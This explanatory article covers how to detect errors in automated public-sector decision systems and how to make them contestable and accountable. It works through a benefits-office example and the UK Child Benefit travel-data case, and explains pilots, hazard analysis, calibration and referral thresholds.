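# Catching AI errors early, and making AI decisions open to challenge and accountable

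## What counts as an error, a challenge and an answer for it

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a medical treatment. Some of these systems apply fixed rules or compare one database with another. Others are learned models, which use patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is to be true of a new one. All of them make mistakes, and since one system may handle every case an organisation receives, a single fault can affect thousands of people before anyone notices it. Organisations can try to catch errors before they do harm, give the people affected a way to challenge decisions, and make sure that someone has to answer for errors and correct them. Writers use the terms "error", "contestability" and "accountability" in several senses, and some disagreements in the field are about which sense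 is meant.

### A benefits office and its mistakes

In an invented example, a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, and 2% of them come from people who are not eligible. A model scores every claim and flags as suspicious 80% of the ineligible claims and 5% of the eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
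| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

The 4,900 are wrongful flags, or false positives, where the model marks a problem that does not exist. The 400 are missed cases, or false negatives, where the model does not mark a real problem. Wrongful flags harm eligible claimants through delay, suspicion or lost income, while missed cases cost public money. Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are right, about 25%.

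That figure surprises people who have just read that the model catches 80% of ineligible claims and disturbs only 5% of eligible ones. The cause is the low base rate, meaning the small share of claims that are ineligible to begin with. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of ineligible claims that the model flags, and f for the share of eligible claims that it flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

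With b at 2%, the share of flags that are right is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. If 20% of claims were ineligible, 80% of the same model's flags would be right. At the office's actual base rate, f would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half the flags to be right. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the model classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, while flagging nobody would classify 98% correctly.

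A real office would find this table harder to fill in, because the correct answer for a case (its ground truth) often arrives late or never.

### Wrong about the person, or wrong on the data

Counting errors requires a standard of correctness, and there is more than one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate three things that ordinary talk about "the decision" runs together. In the terms of the benefits office:

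- The *normatively correct* decision matches the truth about the person: flag her if she is ineligible, otherwise leave her alone.
- The *epistemically correct* decision matches what her features warrant. Features are the facts that the office takes into account, such as income or address. If p(x) is the true probability that a person with features x is ineligible, and τ is the office's threshold, the office should flag her when p(x) is above τ.
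- The *actual* decision uses the model's estimate of that probability and the feature values on file, either of which may be wrong.

Suppose that 30% of claims with a certain combination of features are ineligible, and that the office flags any claim with more than a 20% chance of being ineligible. An eligible claimant with those features will be flagged. The flag is wrong about her, even though her data justify it. A flag can also be right without having a proper basis, as when the office attaches a stranger's record to a claim, flags the claim because of it, and the claimant happens to be ineligible.

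The distinction limits what better modelling can do. If flagged claims have an average 25% chance of being ineligible, three in four flags will be wrongful even if every probability is exact. At the same threshold, only more information about the claimants would reduce that share.

It also helps to locate the sources of error, since each enters at a different point.

**Input data.** People make mistakes when they enter, transfer or collect information, and even a sound model will turn wrong data into a bad decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give examples of such mistakes, including an outdated employment status, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records that belong to another person of the same name.

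A model's estimates may be wrong in general, or for one person. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue and rates a vegan as high risk because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. That pattern is reasonable, but it doesn't hold for him because he has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. A model can also make accurate predictions of the wrong quantity. Huang and Grote cite the use of health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

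**The rule or threshold.** The office may compute income with an incorrect formula, or set τ badly. The right τ can't be determined from data alone, because it depends on how bad the office considers a missed case compared with a wrongful flag. A threshold of 20% makes sense if a missed case is four times as bad, and 50% if the two are equally bad. Freiesleben and colleagues call this an ethical choice and set disputes about it aside, because their two tests assess a decision maker by its own standards. But a public office must also follow the law. If the law forbids suspending a payment on a one-in-five suspicion, a flag-and-suspend rule at 20% can pass the epistemic test and still be an error. Error therefore has to mean an output or decision that does not match the facts *or* the rules that should have governed it.

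A person can misuse an output even when the output is sound. A flag that means a claim has a one in four chance of being fraudulent is a fair reason to look at the claim, but a member of staff who reads it as a finding of fraud is mistaken. Conversely, Huang and Grote note that people sometimes use their discretion to make up for a poor recommendation.

### Two meanings of contestability

Official texts include a right to challenge AI without defining its scope. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021) collected several of these texts in *Fair and Responsible AI*. Under Australia's AI Ethics Framework, people should have a timely process to challenge "the use or output" of a system. A claimant might challenge the output because she wants her payment back, or the use because she thinks the office should not be scoring claims this way at all. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation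 gives people a right to contest decisions based solely on automated processing. As Lyons and colleagues observe, none of these documents includes guidance for designers on how to build a system that people can contest.

Design research favours a broad meaning of contestability, in which a system stays open to human intervention throughout its life, from the first plans to daily operation. On this view, the system itself needs five features. Built-in safeguards limit what it can do alone, for instance by sending a claim to a person when a second, independent system gives a different result. Interactive controls let staff correct or override an output. Explanations show claimants how the office reached a decision and why it considers the decision justified. Requests for review go to a person with the power to change the result. Tools for scrutiny, such as documentation and performance figures,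 let outsiders examine the whole system.

Six development practices go with the features. Before building anything, the organisation anticipates harm and sets limits (ex-ante safeguards). It lets affected people dispute the choice of data and model while both can still change, which is known as an agonistic approach. It assures quality during development, and again after launch. To mitigate risk, it teaches staff and claimants where the system is weak. It also submits to oversight by third parties such as regulators and civil-society groups. All this comes from a review of papers published between 2016 and 2021, many of which had not tested what they proposed, so it is a much better guide to what researchers think contestability requires than to what works.

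Huang and Grote prefer a narrow meaning, which is providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. "Revoked" is their shorthand for a range of remedies, including review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. They want to keep justifying a model for a whole population separate from disputing one decision, because the two require different information. Experts establish a model's reliability with statistics on its overall record, and the organisation bears the burden of proof. In a dispute over one decision, a layperson has to find the error and needs facts she can use.

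Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how strong her case must be. A *triggering* standard is enough to start a review, and an *overturn* standard is enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the lower one. Freiesleben and colleagues, who also work with a narrow meaning, look for evidence that warrants reversal and identify three kinds of it. The two papers also differ on whether the parties' interests align. Freiesleben and colleagues assume they do, since a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but concede that many real settings are not like that. Huang and Grote treat the relation as adversarial from the start, because an institution may prefer that nobody find an error that could lose it trust or expose it to liability. It is safer for a benefits office to design around the adversarial assumption, because an office under pressure to report savings gains little from discovering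 that a suspension was wrong.

Both papers distinguish contestability from recourse, which is advice on what a person can change to get a different decision next time. Recourse assumes the present decision is correct. A rejected job applicant may find it useful to hear "One more internship would have got you an interview", but such advice doesn't help the 4,900 eligible claimants, because they have nothing about themselves to change.

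The narrow meaning can be checked, because the claimant either received usable information or did not. But Huang and Grote assume full automation for simplicity, so their account doesn't cover a decision that a staff member makes after seeing a flag. The narrow meaning also doesn't require an office that reverses every successfully disputed flag to change the threshold that produced them. The broad meaning covers both problems, but it includes so much (testing, training, oversight) that an office could list many good practices while its claimants still had no way to get a wrong decision changed. A workable definition is that a system is contestable if it lets people challenge its decisions effectively and have wrong ones reversed.

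### Accountability as a relation

A successful challenge changes one decision, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone explain why the decision was wrong. Requiring that explanation is a matter of accountability, a word often used to mean little more than good conduct. Most work on algorithms borrows its definition from Bovens, who was writing about the government of the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship with two parties. One of them, the actor, has to describe what it did and give its reasons. The other, the forum, can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. The actor might be the benefits office or its director, and the forum might be a court, an auditor or a parliament.

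Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences, and some would consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of sanctions, whether or not anyone imposes them, separates being held to account from merely supplying information. He uses the word "consequences" to include forums such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish but do obtain redress. By the same reasoning, transparency alone is not accountability. If the office publishes its 4,900 wrongful flags on a website but no particular body has the task of questioning it about them, nobody has held it to account.

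Later writers have adapted the scheme to software. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards against which a forum judges conduct. In the benefits office example, a forum can't judge whether flagging 5% of eligible claimants is good or bad until someone has set an acceptable rate. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party, alongside the developers or operators who act and the regulators who judge. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, go further and treat the people who challenge a system as a forum themselves.

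That last step stretches Bovens's own terms, because a claimant can ask questions and reach a judgement but can seldom impose consequences. Pi and colleagues' study of 43 real disputes over AI shows that even a public challenge may not make anyone act. Organisations responded by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting the means of challenge, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and delaying or making tactical concessions. The study cannot show how common each response is, because the researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases.

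### How detection, challenge and accountability depend on one another

Detection comes first because it is the only one of the three that can prevent the harm altogether. Challenges can reveal errors that detection misses, but only those that hurt the claimant. Eligible claimants who lose money have a reason to complain, but the 400 ineligible claimants the model missed do not, so an office that relied only on complaints would never learn about them. Accountability creates pressure to act on the errors that detection and challenges reveal.

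A recent British case shows all three in turn, and how they can fail, though it involved data matching and no learned model. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, compared its claimants with airline travel data to find people who had been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that HMRC removed an early check against payroll tax records for the first rollout, in August 2025, and that far more eligible people lost their payments as a result. By October it had suspended an initial 23,794 claimants. Over the whole rollout it suspended more than 8,000 eligible people without warning. A match was a fair reason to ask claimants a question, but HMRC used it as a reason to stop their payments, and a learned model's flag can be misused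 in the same way just as easily.

Claimants then detected the errors. HMRC reported a rise in calls during October, and within weeks of the first problems it restored the payroll check, reinstated some payments automatically and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone. The explanation came later, through an internal audit and then the National Audit Office. HMRC accepted to the Office that it had taken key decisions without sufficient scrutiny and had not formally assessed their risks. Bovens points out that audit offices can usually expose problems and recommend changes but not enforce them, which is left to parliament. The consequences by April 2026 were apologies, compensation of £3,200 shared among 51 people, and a new procedure that gives claimants a month to prove their eligibility before HMRC suspends a payment.

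## Finding errors before launch: hazard analysis, testing and pilots

An error found before launch takes up some staff time, but no claimant loses money. HMRC looked for errors in its Child Benefit matching by running a pilot for most of 2024. It judged the results a success, but then launched a process that differed from the one it had piloted. A careful launch also needs more than a pilot. The organisation lists what could go wrong, tests the system on its own recent cases, runs it alongside the existing process without acting on its results, tries it on a small number of real people, and only then widens its use in stages.

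### Listing what can go wrong

The list of possible failures comes first because testers need to know what to look for. For each failure, the office should record whom it would harm and how anyone would notice it. Safety engineers have two established methods for identifying failures, and they find different ones.

Failure mode and effects analysis goes through a system part by part. The US military issued a procedure for it in 1949, and carmakers and makers of medical devices still use versions of it. For each part, a team writes down how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and which existing check would catch it. The team then gives scores from 1 to 10 for how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number. One row for the benefits office, with invented scores, might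 look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Cause | Existing check | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between a claim and an employer's pay record | The link attaches a stranger's record | The office flags an eligible claimant and delays her payment | Same name and date of birth | None until she complains | 8 × 4 × 9 = 288 |

If the office also required the national insurance number to match, the occurrence score might fall to 2. If it showed claimants the pay record before acting on it, the detection score might fall to 4. Severity would stay at 8, because a mistake that got through would do just as much harm, so the product would be 64. The scores are rough judgements, so a problem with a product of 288 isn't necessarily four and a half times as dangerous as one with 64, and a rare catastrophe can have a lower product than a frequent nuisance. A team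 should therefore look at every row with a high severity score, whatever its product.

That method assumes that something breaks. In decision systems a great deal of harm happens while every part works as designed, and for this Leveson and Thomas set out system-theoretic process analysis in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back to each controller. Then they take each control action and ask when it would be dangerous, and finally they work out how that could come about. A row for the benefits office looks like this:

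| Control action | Not taken when needed | Taken when wrong | Too early or too late | Too long or too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker suspends a payment | The office keeps paying an ineligible claimant | An eligible claimant loses income | The suspension starts before the claimant can reply | The suspension continues after she has sent proof |

A suspension can start too early even when the model, the screen and the caseworker all do what the office designed them to do. The model flags a claim, and the caseworker's screen displays "high risk" but doesn't show that only one flag in four is right. Office rules call for suspension on a flag, so he suspends the payment and posts a letter asking for proof on the same day. The remedy is to constrain the process so that no payment is suspended until the claimant has had a month to reply and someone has read the reply. This constraint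 also gives the later pilot something to measure.

Both methods depend on who takes part, because claimants and advisers know about failures that analysts don't think of. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC held a single online meeting with advice groups in January 2025, without taking minutes. After the rollout went wrong, one organisation suggested that HMRC simply ask people whether they had taken the trip in question.

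### What a test on past cases can show

The next step is to test the system on the deployer's own recent cases, because a developer's figures may come from another region, another year or another mix of claimants. The benefits office should use claims that are more recent than the model's training data, and it should not assume its past decisions were correct. Staff investigated only the claims they already suspected, so the files contain almost nothing about ineligible claims that nobody noticed. Experienced staff need to carefully re-decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's scores.

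Suppose that they check 300 of the system's decisions and find no errors. It is tempting to conclude that the system makes none. But if the true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of a clean result satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p this gives p ≈ 3/n

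Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If 300 cases contain no errors, the office can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. A 1% error rate on 100,000 claims a year would mean 1,000 wrong decisions. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. These figures assume that the cases are a random sample of the claims the system will handle, and that the checkers recognise errors.

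Small groups need their own samples. If 4% of claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. Even if the office finds no errors in those 12 cases, the group's error rate could be as high as 22%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the office needs 300 self-employed claimants, and it would have to draw about 7,500 claims at random to get them. Sampling the group separately takes much less work. When the office calculates an overall rate, it weights each group's rate by that group's share of all claims.

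Rare outcomes raise the same problem. Because only 2% of claims are ineligible, a random sample of 300 will include about six ineligible ones, far too few to tell whether the model catches 80% of them or 50%. Even a sample of 300 eligible claimants from one group can reveal only a severe problem, not modest unfairness. If the model flags 15 of them, its true rate of wrongful flags for that group could easily be anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%.

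### Silent runs, pilots and stages

In a silent run, the system scores live claims, but staff don't see the scores and decide the claims as usual. This catches problems that don't show up in old files, such as a field that arrives empty or a data feed that runs a week late. A month would cover about 8,300 claims at the benefits office and should produce around 540 flags. If it produces 1,500, the live data differ from the test data, and the office has found this out before any claimant is affected. Staff still have to investigate a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims, because the usual process won't establish the right answer for most claims.

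A silent run doesn't show how people react to the output. Caseworkers may read too much into a flag. Claimants may not understand the letter or may lack the documents it asks for, and more people may call than the phone lines can handle. Only a pilot on real cases tests these things, and it should use the same letters, deadlines and kind of staff as the full launch.

A pilot on 2,000 claims should produce about 130 flags, roughly 32 of them right. Before the pilot starts, the office writes down the conditions for stopping it. It might stop the pilot if fewer than 23 flags are right, which has about a 2% chance of happening if the model performs as it did in testing. It might also stop if any eligible claimant waits more than two weeks for a delayed payment. Setting these limits in advance makes them harder to explain away once managers have promised savings.

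The office then widens the pilot in stages, and each stage must wait for the results of the one before. Enquiries take weeks to close, and the easy ones close first, so early results mostly reflect the easy ones.

### HMRC's pilot and what HMRC launched

HMRC did not use a machine-learning model, but launching one raises the same questions. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC knew the main hazard from the start, because the Home Office had warned that its travel data could not establish where someone lived. The records came mainly from passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they included people who booked a flight but never took it. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to have stayed abroad.

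For the pilot, between March and December 2024, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC dropped 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death, and then experienced staff checked payroll tax records (PAYE, for Pay As You Earn) for signs that claimants still worked in the UK. That check cleared another 527 people without HMRC having to contact them. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

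HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending payments immediately. The same result also meant that 1,411 eligible families lost their payments during the pilot. One of the pilot's aims was to understand how claimants experienced the process, but HMRC mainly monitored counts of fraud and losses prevented, and the pilot did very well by those measures.

Three things then changed. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, because the experienced people meant to run it were not yet available and HMRC considered it too complicated for their temporary replacements. They also adopted a longer, untested letter, with 14 pages and more than 70 questions, for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. Third, the Home Office accidentally searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months, which HMRC discovered only after the rollout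 had begun. The share of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so the figure HMRC was monitoring did not reveal the error.

The results, as of April 2026, compare as follows:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
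| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Cleared by the payroll check after suspension | 0 | 5,327 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 628 |

The National Audit Office compares the two stages by the share of investigated matches that HMRC confirmed as ineligible, which fell from 54% to 38%. Dropping the payroll check and bringing it back later could not by itself have changed this share much, because both percentages count the people whom the check cleared, whether early or late. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and adds that the payroll check it brought back was more lenient than the original. The longer travel period may also have contributed.

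Moving the check did change who lost money while HMRC found out. In the pilot, 39% of the families whose payments stopped were eligible, compared with 59% in the rollout.

HMRC began in stages but did not wait for results. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and more than 21,000 in the next seven. Claimants had a month to reply, so when the expansion began in mid-September, the deadline had passed for fewer than 1,000 of them. Calls then rose from 4% of active enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later. A stopping rule based on calls could have halted the rollout at that point, although the rate had also reached 10% in August, when numbers were small. HMRC recognised around mid-October that it had to act, but its busiest week for new enquiries, with 5,240, began on 20 October.

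An average can hide large regional differences, as it did in Northern Ireland. People there often fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin and then by land, so only half of the trip appears in the data. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated in Northern Ireland were eligible. That is 90%, compared with about 61% overall. If Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot as in the rollout, the pilot would have included roughly 130 enquiries there, enough to reveal a gap of that size if HMRC had counted them separately.

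### How many families, and at what gain

Published counts of eligible families whose payments HMRC stopped range from 3,600 to 17,000. The counts differ mainly because HMRC made them at different times and included different cases.

By November 2025 HMRC had restored more than 3,600 payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) put the total at about 17,000 by January. That figure was too high because HMRC had included cases it had assessed beforehand and never opened, according to a summary of its March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected count was 13,700.

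The "over 8,000" in the National Audit Office's press release appears to cover only the 8,829 people HMRC confirmed as eligible after an enquiry. Another 5,327 had lost their payments before the late payroll check cleared them, which brings the total to 14,156. By 27 July 2026, as more people won reconsideration, Marks put the total at about 14,400, with about 9,300 ineligible. This is the best current figure, but it could be too high, because HMRC accepted some people as eligible on the basis of a telephone call, or too low, because some of the people whose payments it ended for not replying may have been eligible.

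The monthly figures also show that early pilot results can mislead. The share of closed cases that were ineligible rose from 8% at the end of December 2025 to 41% two months later. Eligible families answered quickly because they wanted their money back, while HMRC often established ineligibility by waiting and receiving no reply.

Against this harm, HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had originally assumed savings of £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. That return includes HMRC's costs but not the claimants'. Marks now expects the longer-term savings to fall short of the £350 million estimated in the 2024 Budget.

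In its defence, HMRC also told the National Audit Office that staff, not an automated system, took each decision to suspend. It had expected to affect less than 1% of recipients, and thought a small administrative burden on them was better than asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility periodically. It changed the process within two to four weeks of the first problems, backdated the payments it restored, and received few complaints. The comparison with universal reconfirmation is a serious argument, because Child Benefit can otherwise run for 16 years without any contact. But a family asked to reconfirm its eligibility keeps its income while it fills in the form. The low number of complaints proves little, since HMRC counted complaints about all its Child Benefit compliance work together and could not calculate how long eligible families had waited for their money. *HMRC ‘must learn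 lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reported that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, praised the pilot but called the first rollout "poorly managed".

HMRC had considered the payroll check too hard for the new staff, but within weeks it trained them to run a simplified version. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, and by the middle of November it had automatically restored the 5,327 payments.

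The relaunch in March 2026 looked much more like a staged launch. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first and 100 a week from late April, while a separate team checked the handling of every case. HMRC again did the payroll check first. It also added ferry and rail data, excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and asked for two kinds of evidence instead of four. Claimants now get another month after a suspension to send proof, in addition to the month's notice before it.

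By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. In almost half of the closed ones, the claimant was ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout. The pilot's 61% is a fairer comparison, because the payroll check had already removed people there too. It is too early to judge either way, because five in six enquiries are still open. Even after the relaunch, the payroll check cannot clear people who are self-employed or living on benefits, and they make up most of the cases, according to The Detail.

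### Amsterdam stops after its pilot

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a machine-learning model that scored new welfare applications and flagged those that seemed to need investigation. Guo, Geiger and Braun reconstructed its history in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people without cause, and it took more care than most. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a visible contribution from each feature so that staff can see what produced a score. The model's 15 features included an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity.

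Even without these features, the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones when the team tested it on past investigations. The developers gave different weights to the training cases, and the gap nearly closed. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications, and this time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women more often than men. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones who needed investigating. The city ended the project late that year.

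At least two things could explain the reversal. People investigated in the past are a selected group and may not resemble current applicants. A short pilot also yields few wrongful flags in each group, so chance can shift the balance. Amsterdam's result shows that a correction that works on old files may fail on new applicants, though given these explanations it doesn't prove that a fair welfare model is impossible. The city found the problem during the pilot, before the model was screening everyone.

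Amsterdam stopped after its pilot and HMRC went ahead, partly because they defined failure differently. Amsterdam had set out to reduce wrongful investigations, so it counted its pilot as a failure when the number of people under investigation rose. HMRC judged its pilot chiefly by the fraud it found, and did not count the suspension of 1,411 eligible families as a failure.

### A changed process needs a new test

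Amsterdam retested its model after changing it, but HMRC changed its process and relied on the old pilot result. The pilot's records were enough to estimate the effect of moving the payroll check. The check had cleared 13% of matches, which suggests that with 23,794 matches, HMRC would stop payments to about 3,000 families and restore them later. The actual number was 5,327, because the later check was more lenient and other things had also changed. HMRC could have seen the danger from the estimate, but it would have needed a new trial to find out how many families would be affected.

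The new test can be proportionate to the change. For a new letter, it may be enough to watch twenty claimants try to fill it in. A different data period or threshold calls for another silent run and a small pilot. A change of staff also calls for both if the process depends on their judgement, but this change is easy to overlook because the software stays the same.

Someone also has to notice when something changes. The cross-government board approved the data sharing based on the pilot, and HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes, which HMRC regarded as internal. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, and it has since introduced an annual check. A year is a long gap between checks, since HMRC's first rollout began, went wrong and stopped within three months.

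Marks now proposes to extend the period over which HMRC looks for people who have left the country, to make up for some of the lost savings. He promises safeguards, including one against opening enquiries about absences that came before the Child Benefit award. This period was also lengthened by accident in 2025, and the relaunch results cannot show how a longer one will perform. To find out, HMRC would need to test the new period without acting on its matches, check a sample of the extra ones, and then go back to opening a few dozen enquiries a week until most of them had closed.

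## Spotting doubtful predictions and referring them to a person

A launch test measures how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't identify which of today's cases the system has got wrong. HMRC's data matching gave only a yes or a no, and in the first rollout every match HMRC pursued led to a suspended payment. A learned model usually outputs a score too. An organisation can use the score to decide clear cases automatically and refer doubtful ones to a person, provided that the score accurately reflects how likely the prediction is to be correct and the organisation has decided how much doubt it will accept.

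### Checking that 70% means 70%

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with what happens: of the claims it scores at 70%, about 70% turn out to be ineligible. To measure this, the benefits office sorts carefully checked claims into bands by score, and compares the average score in each band with the share that were ineligible. The usual summary weights the gap in each band by the band's share of all claims:

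expected calibration error = sum over bands of (claims in band ÷ all claims) × |share ineligible − average score|

Suppose that the office has checked 10,000 claims, with these results:

| Model's score | Claims | Average score | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 9,350 | 0.4% | 40 (0.4%) |
| 2% to 97% | 550 | 17% | 95 (17%) |
| Above 97% | 100 | 98% | 65 (65%) |

The calibration error is under half a percentage point, because 99% of claims fall in the first two bands, where the scores are nearly exact. In the top band, where the office would most like to act without a review, 35 of the 100 claimants were eligible. The office therefore can't rely on a good average and has to check the bands where it plans to act.

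Several methods correct calibration using checked cases that the model did not train on. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(A × raw score + B)), choosing A and B to best match the observed outcomes. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve that never goes down, so it can correct less regular distortions but needs more data. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives 200 cases as the minimum for isotonic regression. At the benefits office, 200 random claims would include about four ineligible ones. Temperature scaling, common with neural networks, divides the raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities.

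These repairs change the numbers but leave the cases in much the same order. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested this in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but barely improved the choice of photographs to refer. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the order. Similarly, a repair could lower the office's top scores from 98% to 65%, which would stop the office from suspending those 100 claims automatically, but it wouldn't pick out the 35 eligible claimants.

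### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow published the basic rule for referral in 1957, in work on character recognition. In its simplest form, given in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a correct prediction carries no penalty, abstaining carries a fixed penalty, and the system should predict only when its confidence is above a threshold set by the penalties. The benefits office can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two thresholds.

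Suppose that a wrongful suspension costs 900, a missed case 1,500 and a review 30, and that a review always reaches the right answer, which real reviews do not. If p is the probability that a claimant is ineligible, the expected costs are:

- suspend: 900 × (1 − p)
- pay: 1,500 × p
- refer: 30

Suspending is cheaper than a review when 1 − p is below 30/900, which means p is above 96.7%. Paying is cheaper than a review when p is below 30/1,500, or 2%. Claims between these thresholds should go to a person. If the office could not refer claims, it would switch from paying to suspending at p = 37.5%, where either choice costs 562.50 on average. A review that cost more than this would not be worthwhile for any claim.

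Suppose the office's 6,500 flags over a year are the claims that score above 2%. Reviewing them all would cost 195,000, and the 400 missed cases would add 600,000, for a total of 795,000. Automatically suspending all the flagged claims would cost about 5 million, mostly because of the 4,900 wrongful suspensions. That is more than the 3 million it would cost to pay every claim without using the model.

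The rule also depends on calibration. With the uncorrected scores in the table above, the office would automatically suspend about 1,000 claims a year from the top band, 350 of them wrongly, at a cost of 315,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would cost 30,000. By the rule of three, the office would have to check about 90 claims from that band and find every one ineligible before it could be 95% confident that the band's ineligibility rate is above the 96.7% line.

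The thresholds move when the costs do:

| Costs | Pay automatically below | Suspend automatically above |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2% | 96.7% |
| Review costs 90 | 6% | 90% |
| Missed case costs 600 | 5% | 96.7% |
| Wrongful suspension costs 3,000 | 2% | 99% |
| Wrongful suspension costs 100 | 2% | 70% |

The last row shows what an office might calculate if it counted only its own expenses, such as phone calls and reinstating the payment, and left out the claimant's unpaid rent. HMRC's estimate of its return on Child Benefit checks also left out costs to claimants. Managers with a savings target therefore shouldn't set these figures alone. Whoever answers publicly for the policy should set them, after hearing from claimants' advisers, and publish them before launch. The law may also forbid some suspensions even if the figures favour them.

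Staff time also limits how many claims the office can review. The office would refer about 5,500 claims a year from the middle band. If it could review only 4,000, it might be tempted to move the thresholds until the queue fitted. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. The team first fixes its error limits and review capacity, then chooses a threshold on one set of cases and tests it on another. If no threshold satisfies every limit, the system does not qualify to decide on its own, and the team may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors. The benefits office could keep paying claims that are waiting for review, which would cost money but wouldn't take income from eligible people.

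### The trade-off between errors and workload

An organisation that can't agree on costs can still plot how the error rate changes as the system decides more cases automatically. It sorts test cases from the most to the least confident, then works out the error rate if the system decided only the first 10%, the first 20%, and so on. Researchers call this share the system's coverage. If a system is right in 90% of all cases and is more confident in every correct prediction than in any wrong one, it can decide 90% of cases without a mistake. Every case beyond that is an error, so accuracy at coverage c is then 0.9/c, falling to 90% when the system decides everything. Real systems do worse because they make some errors with high confidence.

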